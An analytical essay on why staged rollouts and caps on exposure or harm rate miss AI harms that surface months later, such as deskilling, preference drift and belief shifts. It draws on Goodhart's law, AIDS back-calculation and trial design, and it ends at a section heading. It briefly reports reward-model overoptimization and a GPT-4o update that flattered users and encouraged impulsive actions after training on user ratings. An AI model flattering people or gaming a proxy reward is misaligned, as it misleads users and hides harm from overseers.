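# Delayed-onset harms from AI and the limits of capping harm by rate

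## Staged release and harm that arrives late

Companies that run large AI products usually release a new version to a small share of users first, watch a set of measurements, and widen the release if nothing looks wrong. This works well for faults that show up within minutes or hours. A delayed-onset harm is damage that becomes measurable only months after people start using a system, such as losing a skill they have stopped practising or a slow shift in their beliefs, and by then the release may have reached everyone.

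AI systems pursue targets that only approximate what people want. A common defence of building them anyway is that people notice the bad results and fix the targets. Delayed harm matters to this defence because it relies on people noticing in time.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Nobody can write down everything they want from a video site or a chatbot, so engineers optimize a proxy, which is something they can measure instead. For example, YouTube's recommender, by the company's own account, used to treat a click as a strong sign that a viewer would like a video. In 2011 the company realized that a click doesn't mean anyone watched. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on one misleading thumbnail after another, and the system would count each click as a success.

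Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Roughly, if huge gaps are rare but not rare enough, a strong optimizer does harm because it picks the options with the very highest scores, and those scores are mostly badly wrong.

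*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender system whose designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four. Because attention is finite, their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement, because diversity and well-being are hard to measure.

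Suppose the site starts at 1 on each of the two measured attributes and 7 on each of the two unmeasured ones, and none can fall below zero. The proxy is then 2 and true utility is 16. The optimizer shifts attention toward the measured attributes. When all four attributes reach 5, the proxy has risen to 10 and true utility to 20, the maximum possible here. But the proxy can still rise, so the optimizer continues until each measured attribute is at about 7.1 and the others are at zero. The proxy and true utility are now both about 14.1, which leaves users worse off than at the start. Anyone who checked during the first part of the run would have seen both numbers rising.

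In that example the floor at zero limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under a technical condition on the set of possible states, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits some attributes eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided those attributes can fall far enough.

Language models show a similar curve. Developers often train a "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that optimizing hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the chatbot's score on a stronger reward model.

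### The case for correcting as you go

The optimistic reply is that a proxy can be changed, as YouTube's was. YouTube added watch time to its signals in 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20%. It later decided that watch time was flawed too, because people stay up late watching videos they would rather not have watched, and it began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Even this measure needed an override, because a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

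Some theory and some evidence support the reply. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who updates the proxy at regular intervals can gain from the optimizer even under adversarial assumptions. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that when simulated developers repeatedly retrained the reward model, over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and never removed the problem. Repairs can also introduce new faults. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) explored ranking Twitter posts by what users said they wanted instead of by engagement. This ranking showed users less angry and partisan content but possibly more content that reinforced their existing views.

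People disagree about how far repair can go. Carl Shulman, commenting on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), expects people with fairly well-aligned AI to immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to largely reverse things like click-maximization. Christiano accepts that repairs work for a while, but expects them to become too hard as the systems grow more complex.

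The correction lag is the time between a proxy starting to cause harm and its repair. If the harm accrues steadily, the total is roughly the harm per person per week, times the number of people, times the weeks of lag. The optimistic reply holds only if that total stays small or the harm is at least reversible. The total stayed small for misleading tennis thumbnails, which wasted some minutes of viewers' time before a better ranking fixed the problem. But a better ranking doesn't by itself restore a skill that users have lost or a belief they used to hold.

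The theoretical result has the same weakness. In the model, the person chooses each new proxy by looking at the current state of the world. If today's optimization causes damage that won't appear until next spring, the current state looks fine and the person has no reason to change anything.

### How a staged rollout works

Staged release is the main tool for limiting damage while people find out what is wrong. Suppose a company moves a random 1% of its chatbot's users to a new version and leaves the rest on the old one for comparison. After some hours or days, the team compares the two groups on errors, speed, user ratings and whatever else it tracks. It then decides whether to widen the release, hold it or undo it, a decision point called a rollout gate. If the evidence is acceptable, the share goes to 5%, then 25%, then 100%, with a gate before each increase.

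Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the small early group a "canary", after the birds that coal miners used to detect gas. It recommends monitoring the clearest signs of trouble first, such as crashes and failed requests. Some companies automate the decision to widen a release. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes an algorithm that widens the release as fast as possible while keeping the risk of worsening a metric within a preset threshold.

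A staged release is usually quick. LinkedIn ran over 5,000 experiments a year when Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) described its system in *SQR*. An average experiment took four stages of about six days each, which they thought was often too slow. When the rollout is complete, the comparison group is gone unless the company keeps a holdout group of randomly chosen users on the old version to measure long-run effects. At LinkedIn this was an optional last phase that might hold back 5% of users, usually for over a month.

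An exposure cap is one of several kinds of limit that work alongside the gates. It restricts how many people may use a system, or how much total use the system may get, regardless of the measurements. Each percentage in a staged rollout is a temporary exposure cap. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* gives a smaller "blast radius", the engineering term for how far a fault's effects spread, as a reason for releasing changes gradually. A cap on the number of people does not limit the dose, which is the amount and duration of one person's exposure, so someone in the first 1% can still use the product all day.

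A harm-rate cap slows or stops a system when observed harm per unit of time exceeds a limit. Unlike an exposure cap, it requires a measurement of harm. A circuit breaker is an automatic stop of this type. *Circuit Breaker* (2014) explains the software pattern, in which a small program sits between a caller and a service and counts consecutive failures. When the count reaches a threshold (five in the example code), the program "trips" and blocks further calls. After a pause, it lets one trial call through and resumes normal service if that call succeeds.

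Staged release works very well on faults that appear quickly. For example, a service might handle 10 million requests an hour and get a new version that fails on 20% of the requests it receives. If the company releases it to everyone and takes five minutes to notice and undo the change, about 167,000 requests fail. At the 1% stage, about 1,700 fail in the same five minutes. Google gives a similar example with a 5% canary, where a 20% error rate becomes 1% across the whole service, and warns that this overall rate may be indistinguishable from ordinary background errors. The team has to compare the new version directly with the old one, which makes the fault obvious.

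Failed requests are easy to catch because the harm appears at the moment of exposure and shows up in a number the company already watches. A circuit breaker that counts these failures would miss a slow harm, because every call succeeds and the count stays at zero. Even if somebody stopped the system by hand, the breaker's trial call would succeed and the breaker would switch the system back on.

### Harm that comes late, builds slowly or goes unmeasured

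The wait has two parts. Onset delay is the time from exposure to the first measurable harm. Detection delay is the time from measurable harm to a decision to act on it. For the failed requests, onset delay is close to zero and detection delay is a few minutes.

Engineers also plan for somewhat longer delays. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* describes a monitoring system for its Azure cloud service, where some faults take several days to appear. A fast analysis covers the hour before and after each deployment, and a slower one generally covers 30 days. When a new fault appears, the system rates recent releases as likelier causes than old ones. This is sensible for software, where new faults tend to come from new changes, but it would make the true cause of a harm that took half a year to develop look less likely. Google advises that a canary for slow batch jobs, such as video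 encoding, should last at least as long as one complete unit of work. That advice transfers better to delayed harms, and for a harm with a six-month onset delay it would mean a canary of at least six months.

People often describe a harm as "delayed" when something else has gone wrong, and the remedies are different.

Sometimes the harm begins long after release. In July 2026 Microsoft began rolling out an update to the gateway servers that carry Microsoft 365 traffic. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that the update ran worldwide for more than three months without causing problems. On November 12, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three ordinary conditions coincided: reduced server capacity, extra traffic from Teams, and the North American peak. Within two hours, the outage reached its worst point, with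 more than 80% of the gateway servers unresponsive. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a Microsoft executive explaining that the usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change several months old. A release gate in July that relied on live service data would have detected no problem.

The analogy with harm to people is imperfect because the bug had no effect until something triggered it, whereas a skill fades through the exposure itself. Better testing might also have found the bug early, since Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines, where the problem was milder.

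In other cases the harm begins at once but accumulates too slowly to notice. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that cuts revenue by 1%. With 10% of users on the new version, LinkedIn could not detect the loss even after two weeks, but with 50% it could do so in two days. The smaller test would also lose more revenue, because two weeks at 10% adds up to 1.4 days of the site's full traffic, while two days at 50% adds up to one. A tight exposure cap can therefore backfire when a harm is small and steady, because too few people are in the test for the effect to stand out from noise. Adding users helps, but waiting longer helps surprisingly little. For most of LinkedIn's metrics, the benefit of waiting fell off sharply after the first week.

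Some harm is present early but not measured. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, another example of Goodhart's law. Users in a small-scale test before launch seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment checks tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

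Waiting longer at that gate would have helped little if the team had kept watching the same numbers, but a suitable test might have caught the problem before any user saw it. The episode also partly supports the optimistic reply, because the fault was obvious enough for users and staff to spot in a weekend, and OpenAI began a full rollback on April 28, four days after the rollout started.

### Preferences, skills and beliefs

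The harms that worry people most here can appear late, build slowly and go unmeasured. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, argue that standard safety tests miss them because those tests mostly judge one response at a time. Every reply in a conversation can pass these tests even if the conversation is part of a pattern that does damage over months.

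Preference drift is a change in what people want caused by the system serving them. Ibrahim and colleagues imagine a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months and gradually becomes emotionally dependent on it. If the student ends up wanting human company less than before, that is preference drift. It is hard to measure with surveys because the companion has already changed what the student wants by the time they answer, and they may rate it higher and higher along the way.

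Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a system does the work. If a junior programmer lets an AI assistant fix every bug, and the fixes are good, the work gets done faster and the employer's figures improve. The loss would appear only when the programmer works without the assistant, and a company has little reason to test that as part of a normal release.

Epistemic effects are changes in what people believe or in how well they form beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues use hiring as an example. One slightly biased answer about a candidate may have limited impact, but a manager who sees the same bias over many sessions may adopt it when judging candidates. The manager wouldn't report this as a fault, because a distorted belief feels like any other belief to the person who holds it.

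These examples are hypothetical, and only evidence can show how often such harms happen, how large they are and how long they take. But if some of them take months, they raise two questions about staged release. Do caps still help when nobody can see the harm until long after the exposure, and some of it is already committed, meaning that it will happen even if the company stops the system at once? And can the company hold a rollout gate long enough for the harm to appear, when a typical stage lasts about a week?

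## What a cap can do when harm is delayed

Suppose a company plans to offer an AI tutor to a million people. It starts with 1% of them, or 10,000 people, and doubles the number every four weeks. The tutor will eventually harm 2% of the people who use it, but nobody can measure any harm until 26 weeks after a person starts. Suppose also that quitting early doesn't reduce a person's risk.

In week 26 the harm appears in the first group, and the team counts 200 cases. By then about 905,000 people have started using the tutor. Even if the company shuts it down that day, roughly 17,900 more cases will follow.

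### How committed harm outruns visible harm

X(t) is the number of people who have started by week t, p is the share of them who will come to harm, and L is the onset delay in weeks. Only people who started at least L weeks ago have had time to show harm, so visible harm is p·X(t − L). Committed harm, counting cases that have already surfaced, is p·X(t).

Dividing committed harm by visible harm cancels p and leaves X(t)/X(t − L), the factor by which exposure has grown during one onset delay. If exposure doubles every T weeks, it doubles L/T times in that period, so the ratio is 2^(L/T). For the tutor, T is 4 and L is 26, so the ratio is 2^6.5, or about 90. Because the ratio doesn't depend on p, the visible count understates rare and common harms by the same factor.

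Going from 1% to 100% takes about 6.6 doublings, or about 27 weeks at four weeks each, so the first group's harm surfaces a few days before the rollout ends. If the team then needs a month to agree that the 200 cases are real, everyone will have started by the time it does. An experiment of LinkedIn's average length would have finished five months before the first case.

Slower growth helps a great deal:

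| Exposure doubles every | Time from 1% to 100% | Share of users who have started by week 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 13 weeks | 100% |
| 4 weeks | 27 weeks | 90% |
| 8 weeks | 53 weeks | 10% |
| 13 weeks | 86 weeks | 4% |
| 26 weeks | 173 weeks | 2% |

Epidemiologists faced this problem with AIDS. In *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* (1986), Morgan and Curran projected for the Centers for Disease Control that the United States would have a total of 270,000 AIDS cases by the end of 1991. Doctors and health departments had reported 20,766 by May 1986. Because years usually pass between infection and AIDS, Morgan and Curran expected most cases of the next five years to occur in people who already had the virus. They wrote that even effective prevention of new infections would have little impact on the number of cases before 1990.

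A much shorter delay can also hide many cases if growth is fast. *Inferring the number of COVID-19 cases from recently reported deaths* (Jombart, van Zandvoort and colleagues, 2020) simulates outbreaks in which each case infects two other people and 2% of cases die. On the day of the first death, the median outbreak already had 276 cases, and half of the simulations fell between 93 and 780. One death implies about 50 cases on average, and those cases go on infecting people during the roughly 15 days between first symptoms and death. The same multiplication applies to the tutor, although its harm isn't contagious. One visible case implies 50 people who started using it half a year ago, and about 4,500 who have started by now.

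### Comparing the caps

A harm-rate cap responds to visible harm, which reflects exposure from L weeks earlier. A perfect circuit breaker that stopped the tutor as soon as the first 200 cases appeared would protect the 95,000 people who hadn't started yet, preventing about 1,900 of the 20,000 cases that a full release would cause. A stricter threshold would hardly help, because there is nothing to measure before week 26. New cases would keep rising for 26 weeks after the stop, since they follow sign-ups from half a year earlier, and this might lead the team to conclude wrongly that the tutor wasn't the cause.

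Harm-rate caps work better when exposure grows slowly compared with the delay. If the number of users doubles every 26 weeks, committed harm is only twice visible harm, and stopping at the first sign of harm prevents most of the damage.

An exposure cap works without a signal. If the company limits the tutor to 50,000 people, the tutor will harm at most 1,000 of them, whether the delay is a week or ten years. In general, a cap of N people limits the harm to p·N cases. Even without knowing p, the company can be sure that no more than N users will be harmed.

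*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes a similar approach to cyberattacks that AI makes easier, comparing ways of releasing a model by how much each reduces "effective exposure". For the most advanced models in June 2026, it finds that only internal use clearly keeps expected harm below its proposed limit. The estimates are illustrative, and some forms of restricted access might also meet the limit if audits showed that the safeguards work.

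An exposure cap withholds benefits as well as limiting harm. If the tutor turns out to be harmless and good at teaching, 950,000 people will have gone without it needlessly.

The limit of p·N also depends on the harm staying with the users. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) cites evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Tenants paid those rents, and capping the number of landlords using the software would not have clearly limited the number of tenants affected. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point about emotional harms from chatbots, which can reach third parties and society as well as the user.

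A company could instead limit how many new people start each week. At 10,000 a week, 260,000 people start the tutor during any 26-week period, so the hidden harm never exceeds 5,200 cases, compared with about 17,900 in week 26 under the doubling plan. But the weekly limit doesn't limit the total. If nobody acts, the whole million will have started after 100 weeks, with the same 20,000 cases as before.

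The weekly limit therefore works best together with a stop. If the team recognizes the harm four weeks after it appears and then halts the tutor, 30 weeks of sign-ups will have gone through, for a total of 6,000 cases. Unlike the cap of 50,000 people, this approach still depends on somebody eventually measuring the right thing.

### Recovery and reversibility

All of these counts treat a case as permanent. Many harms fade, and it matters a lot how quickly.

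The number of people currently suffering from a harm is like the water level in a leaking bathtub. New cases flow in at a rate h, and a fraction δ of current cases recovers per unit of time. The level stops rising at h/δ, where recoveries equal new cases.

Suppose a cap holds new cases of a harm to 1,000 a year. If half of the affected people recover within a week, the number living with the harm settles at about 28. If the half-life is two years, the recovery rate δ is about 0.35 per year and the number settles at about 2,900, or 2.9 years' worth of new cases. If nobody recovers, the number grows without limit and reaches 10,000 after ten years. All three outcomes occur under the same cap, so an annual limit on new cases is a poor guide to how many people will end up living with the harm.

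A slow leak also makes early checks look reassuring. With a two-year half-life, even if there is no onset delay, the level after six months is only about 460 people, or 16% of where it will settle.

Rolling back a model stops new exposure but does not reverse the harm already done. Engineers can restore the old software in minutes, but changes in users' beliefs, skills and attachments take longer to fade, if they fade at all. If the harm also has an onset delay of L weeks, new cases keep appearing for L weeks after the rollback.

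Two experiments on the social network X (formerly Twitter) suggest how much recovery can vary. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a test that showed people more or fewer hostile political posts. Those who saw more reported feeling angrier and sadder while using the feed, and those who saw fewer reported the opposite. Neither effect was detectable after the experiment, so in the bathtub model this is a harm with a very fast leak.

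Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a more lasting effect. For about seven weeks in 2023, they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off.

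A change in political opinion isn't automatically a harm. The experiment is also only indirect evidence of persistence, because it compared two different groups of users, one of which had chosen to leave the default setting, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. But the result is what we would expect if the algorithm's effects on users persist after a rollback. It also means that a company could switch a feature off, see no change in its users, and wrongly conclude that the feature had never affected them.

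### How harm depends on dose

The ratio of 90 is based on the assumption that quitting early doesn't help. That is reasonable for an infection, where a single exposure is enough, but it may be wrong for a tutor.

Suppose instead that the tutor causes harm only after 26 full weeks of use. When the first cases appear in week 26, only the original 10,000 people have used the tutor for that long. If the company stops the tutor then, no one else is harmed, and the total is 200 cases instead of 18,100. If the risk builds up evenly with every week of use but still takes months to show, the total is about 4,000, because most users joined recently.

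Two harms that both take six months to appear can differ 90-fold in how much a late stop achieves. *Affective AI Safety* treats long-term harm as happening only after prolonged exposure, which would favour the hopeful case, where a late stop still prevents much of the harm. But this is a way of classifying harms and doesn't establish how any particular one behaves. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who quit early and see whether they come to harm anyway.

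Companies can also limit the dose, for example with a daily limit on messages. Whether this prevents harm depends on how risk rises with use. Suppose a company can provide 12,000 hours of AI tutoring a week, either as 12 hours each for 1,000 people or as 3 hours each for 4,000 people. Suppose also that using the tutor for 12 hours a week harms 12% of people. The table shows how many people are harmed under three assumptions about the risk from smaller doses.

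| How risk rises with weekly hours | 1,000 people, 12 hours each | 4,000 people, 3 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (1% per hour) | 120 | 120 |
| Threshold (no harm below 5 hours) | 120 | 0 |
| Accelerating (with the square of the hours) | 120 | 30 |

If harm occurs only above a threshold, and the lighter schedule stays below it, spreading the use over more people prevents all of the harm. If risk rises with the square of the hours, spreading prevents three quarters of the harm, because four times as many people are exposed but each faces a sixteenth of the risk. If risk rises in proportion to the hours, spreading prevents none of it. If the first hours do most of the damage, spreading increases the harm. For example, if risk rose with the square root of the hours, the lighter schedule would harm 240 people, twice as many as the heavier one.

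In the linear case, spreading the use also makes the harm harder to detect. Suppose the company runs a pilot with 200 people, 10 of whom would have had the problem anyway. At 12 hours a week, the tutor adds 24 cases, and the team would find it hard to miss 34 cases when it expected 10. At 3 hours a week, the tutor adds 6, and a total of 16 could easily be due to chance. The full release causes the same harm under either schedule, but a pilot of the lighter schedule is much more likely to pass.

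Radiation protection faces this problem with very small doses. *Effective dose in medicine* explains that the field assumes a linear relation between dose and lifetime cancer risk, which lets specialists add up a person's exposures, including those far too small to have a demonstrable effect. Proving the true relation at such doses would take studies of tens of millions of people. The assumption is cautious, and a company that applied it to its own product could not dismiss a harm because it was thinly spread.

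Thresholds also differ between people, so a limit of 3 hours that is safe for most users may be too high for the most vulnerable. A pilot in which people happen to use the tutor lightly does not test what happens if some of them start using it all day after launch.

We have little direct evidence on the shape of these curves for AI, and it doesn't match any row of the table. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 2,028 British adults one of five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were most attached to the moderately warm versions and less attached to the warmest. A developer who toned down the warmest version might therefore make users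 more attached. "Dose" here means how intensely the chatbot seeks a relationship, so the curve doesn't show what happens as people spend more hours with it.

### Estimating hidden harm from visible cases

Once some cases have surfaced, researchers can sometimes use them to estimate how many are still hidden. Early in the AIDS epidemic, health departments could count people with AIDS but had no test for the virus. In 1986 the statisticians Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail proposed a way to infer infections from diagnoses, now known as back-calculation. *Extending Bayesian back-calculation to estimate age and time specific HIV incidence* (Brizzi, Birrell and colleagues, 2019) credits them with the method and extends it to estimate infections by age.

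Sun, Nishiura and Xiao (2020), in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, give the basic equation:

A(t) = ∫ I(s) f(t − s) ds, with s running from 0 to t

Here A(t) is the rate of new AIDS cases at time t, I(s) is the rate of new infections at an earlier time s, and f(t − s) is the probability density of an incubation period of length t − s. The equation adds up everyone who caught the virus in the past and is falling ill now. Epidemiologists know A from their records and f from other studies, and solve for I.

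For example, suppose 10% of people infected with a disease fall ill after one year and another 20% after two years. Doctors record the first 100 cases in 2002, so 1,000 people must have been infected in 2001. In 2003 they record 400 cases. Of these, 200 come from the 2001 group (20% of 1,000). The other 200 are 10% of the 2002 group, so 2,000 people must have been infected in 2002, twice as many as the year before.

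Now suppose the case counts are the same, but the researchers had the first number wrong and only 5% of people fall ill after one year. The 100 cases in 2002 then imply 2,000 infections in 2001. That group alone produces all 400 cases in 2003, so no one was infected in 2002 and the epidemic is over. Sun and colleagues describe the method's strong dependence on the incubation period as a standing weakness.

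The method also needs nearly complete case counts and a delay that stays the same or changes in a known way. CDC's *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States* describes the adjustments this required. Most of its analysts assumed a median incubation period of about ten years. CDC corrected for slow reporting and raised its projections by 18% because only about 85% of diagnosed cases reached its records. Some analysts also had to allow for treatments that began to delay the disease in 1987.

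Recent HIV infections are the hardest to estimate from AIDS cases, because almost none have led to AIDS yet. In a comment on a paper by Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell, the statisticians John Carlin and Andrew Gelman pointed out that infections could jump in the last year or two and hardly change the number of AIDS cases. CDC faced this problem when one analyst's back-calculation implied only about 10,000 infections among American adults and adolescents from 1986 through 1988. Data from military personnel suggested many more, so CDC based its projections on an alternative that assumed 50,000.

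*Projecting the Number of New AIDS Cases in the U.S* (1992) found errors in the other direction too. Back-calculation and simple extrapolation had both tended to predict too many cases, often by a wide margin, mainly because new infections had fallen considerably. This matters for committed harm too, because reducing exposure did work, but its effect took years to appear in the case counts.

The approach can be very useful when delays are less extreme. *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections* (Brännström, Sjödin and Rocklöv, 2022) inferred COVID-19 infections from deaths and concluded that in March 2020 unreported infections probably outnumbered reported ones by at least ten to one.

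An AI company would start from the opposite position. Its logs show who used the product and when, so it knows the exposure that epidemiologists had to infer, but it doesn't know what share of people will be harmed or how long the harm will take to appear. In the tutor example, 200 cases among 905,000 users suggest that one person in 4,500 is harmed, when the true figure is one in 50. If the team recorded when each affected person had started, it would see that all 200 came from the first 10,000 users, and it could correct the estimate.

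But someone first has to recognize the cases. AIDS was a distinctive illness that health departments actively looked for. No one keeps a similar register of people who have lost a skill or come to want different things, and researchers would have to estimate the length of the delay from studies that follow particular groups, such as students or doctors.

### The best case for caps

A cap on the number of people exposed works even when nobody knows the delay, the dose-response curve or what kind of harm to look for, so these gaps in knowledge are a good reason to use one. The cap limits the scale of a mistake, which matters most when the mistake is irreversible.

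Caps also leave more time to act before a product is widely used. If exposure doubles every eight weeks instead of every four, about 95,000 people will have started using the tutor when the first cases appear, rather than 905,000. Meanwhile, outside researchers can run their own trials, and the company can develop a better version. A cap also preserves a large comparison group of people who have never used the tutor.

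The extra time helps only if someone uses it to learn about the harm. A company that limits the tutor to 50,000 people for three months and then releases it on schedule, having learned nothing, has only postponed the harm.

Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on the product. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tutor is harmful in the way described, and a 90% chance that it is fine. Compared with an immediate release to everyone, holding it at 50,000 people for 26 weeks makes 950,000 people wait half a year, a loss of 475,000 person-years of tutoring. If the tutor is harmful and the company finds out in week 26, the cap has prevented 19,000 cases. Given the 10% chance of harm, the cap prevents 1,900 cases on average, so people lose about 250 person-years of tutoring for each case prevented. This seems reasonable if the harm is a permanent loss of ability and the tutor is only slightly better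 than the alternatives, but the cap would be a terrible choice if the harm were mild and the product were saving lives.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) considers the related objection that long studies are expensive and may delay useful systems. It answers by asking for more evidence where a slow harm is more plausible, so a tool for one isolated task faces a lighter evaluation than a personal adviser people consult every day. The same rule would suit caps. A program that converts file formats hardly needs one, while an AI companion for teenagers could reasonably stay limited to a small number of users for a long time.

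## How long a rollout gate would have to wait

Suppose the company with the AI tutor waits to check for delayed harm at a rollout gate before each expansion, from 1% of its million users to 5%, then 25%, then everyone. The harm takes six months to become measurable, and the team needs another month to analyse the results and decide. If the company repeats that wait for each newly added group, every gate takes seven months and the full release comes after 21 months.

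The company could instead hold the release at 1%, follow those 10,000 people for seven months, and then widen it at the usual speed of about a week per stage. If the tutor turns out to be harmless, the people left waiting lose about 600,000 person-years of tutoring, compared with about 1.6 million under the 21-month plan. If the tutor is harmful and the harm appears on schedule, both plans stop in month seven with the same 200 cases.

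The slower plan does better when the company has guessed the delay wrong. Suppose the harm takes ten months to appear. With a single gate in month seven, the company finds nothing, everyone has the tutor a few weeks later, and all 20,000 cases follow. With three gates, the harm appears in the first group while only 50,000 people have started, so the total is 1,000 cases.

### How many people a trial needs

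A long wait is wasted if the trial is too small to detect the harm. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To compare two percentages p₁ and p₂ on those terms, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. A study of colonoscopies provides a realistic effect size. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before an AI tool arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. Detecting a fall of that size takes about 820 patients per group. Detecting a fall one-sixth as large, from 28.4% to 27.4%, takes about 31,600 per group, or 38 times as many.

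Long trials also lose people. A survey of users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, lost 63% of its participants in a year. If people kept leaving at that pace, a company would have to recruit the following numbers per group to have enough left at the end:

| Length of trial | Share still taking part | Recruits to detect a six-point fall | Recruits to detect a one-point fall |
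|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 61% | 1,350 | 51,900 |
| 12 months | 37% | 2,220 | 85,300 |
| 24 months | 14% | 6,000 | 231,000 |

Recruiting more people doesn't help if those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose the tutor raises the share of people with some problem from 10% to 20%, so that 200 of 1,000 users have it. If 160 of them drop out, along with 470 of the others, the trial has lost 63% of its participants. Of the 370 who remain, 40 have the problem, or 11%, which is almost the same as the 10% in the comparison group. Without data on the 630 missing people, the true figure could be anywhere from 4% to 67%.

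The bias can also go the other way, for example if people who become dependent on a product are the ones who keep answering surveys about it. The best remedy is probably to pay people to come back for a final test, including those who have stopped using the product.

For a company with 100 million users, the time a trial takes is a tighter limit than the number of people it needs, because recruiting more people doesn't make a skill fade any faster. A one-year trial that could detect a one-point fall would need about 171,000 people in total, or less than 0.2% of the company's users. The company could also look for rare harms, since detecting a rise from one person in 10,000 to two takes about 235,000 people per group.

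A larger trial can shorten the wait if the onset delay varies from person to person. If 5% of an eventual six-point fall is present after two months, the difference at that point is 0.3 points, which a trial with about 350,000 people per group could detect. The company might then act in month three instead of month seven. But it would have to test how well 700,000 people do a task without the AI, which costs far more than reading a number from a log. For a start-up or a chain of clinics with a few thousand users, the number of people may well be a tighter limit than the onset delay.

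### New models arrive before the trial ends

The leading developers replaced their models much more often than every seven months in 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the earliest date the company might retire each Claude model. These dates appear to fall one year after launch, as the date for Claude Fable 5.2 does. If so, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, Opus 4.7 on April 16, Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, an average of about eight weeks apart. A seven-month trial of Opus 4.6 that began on launch day would have ended in early September, after three successors had come out.

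OpenAI released models at a similar pace. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026) reports that the company announced GPT-5.5 in April. GPT-5.6 came out on July 9. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the US administration had asked OpenAI to delay it. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI said the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk and therefore released it in stages, but 9to5Mac quotes a plan to reach all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 on November 17.

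Older models are also retired. GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT on October 14, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces OpenAI's notices. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol, that generation's flagship, from ChatGPT's chat mode on December 23. Neither will have lasted six months there, so a harm with a six-month onset delay would appear only after the model that caused it had been withdrawn.

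A model can change during a trial even if its name stays the same. On October 29, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and less flattering. The update applied to people on the free and cheapest plans, but not to the main model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. If researchers had been studying whether flattery distorts beliefs, some of their participants would have started getting less of it partway through the trial.

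Whether an old result still applies depends on what caused the harm. If programmers lose skill because an assistant writes their code, a better assistant that writes more of it will probably reduce their skill at least as much. A result about flattery is less likely to still apply, because a developer can change a chatbot's tone in a single update.

A company could keep the trial group on the old model. Anthropic generally keeps public models available to software developers for about a year and gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring one, so a seven-month study is feasible but a two-year study isn't. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers with studies under way. Participants might also leave if everyone else has a better model.

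The alternative is to compare people who always get the latest version with people who get none. This measures the effect of the product as people use it, but it can't show which version caused any harm, so it is of limited use for deciding whether to release the next one.

### Comparison groups that use other AI

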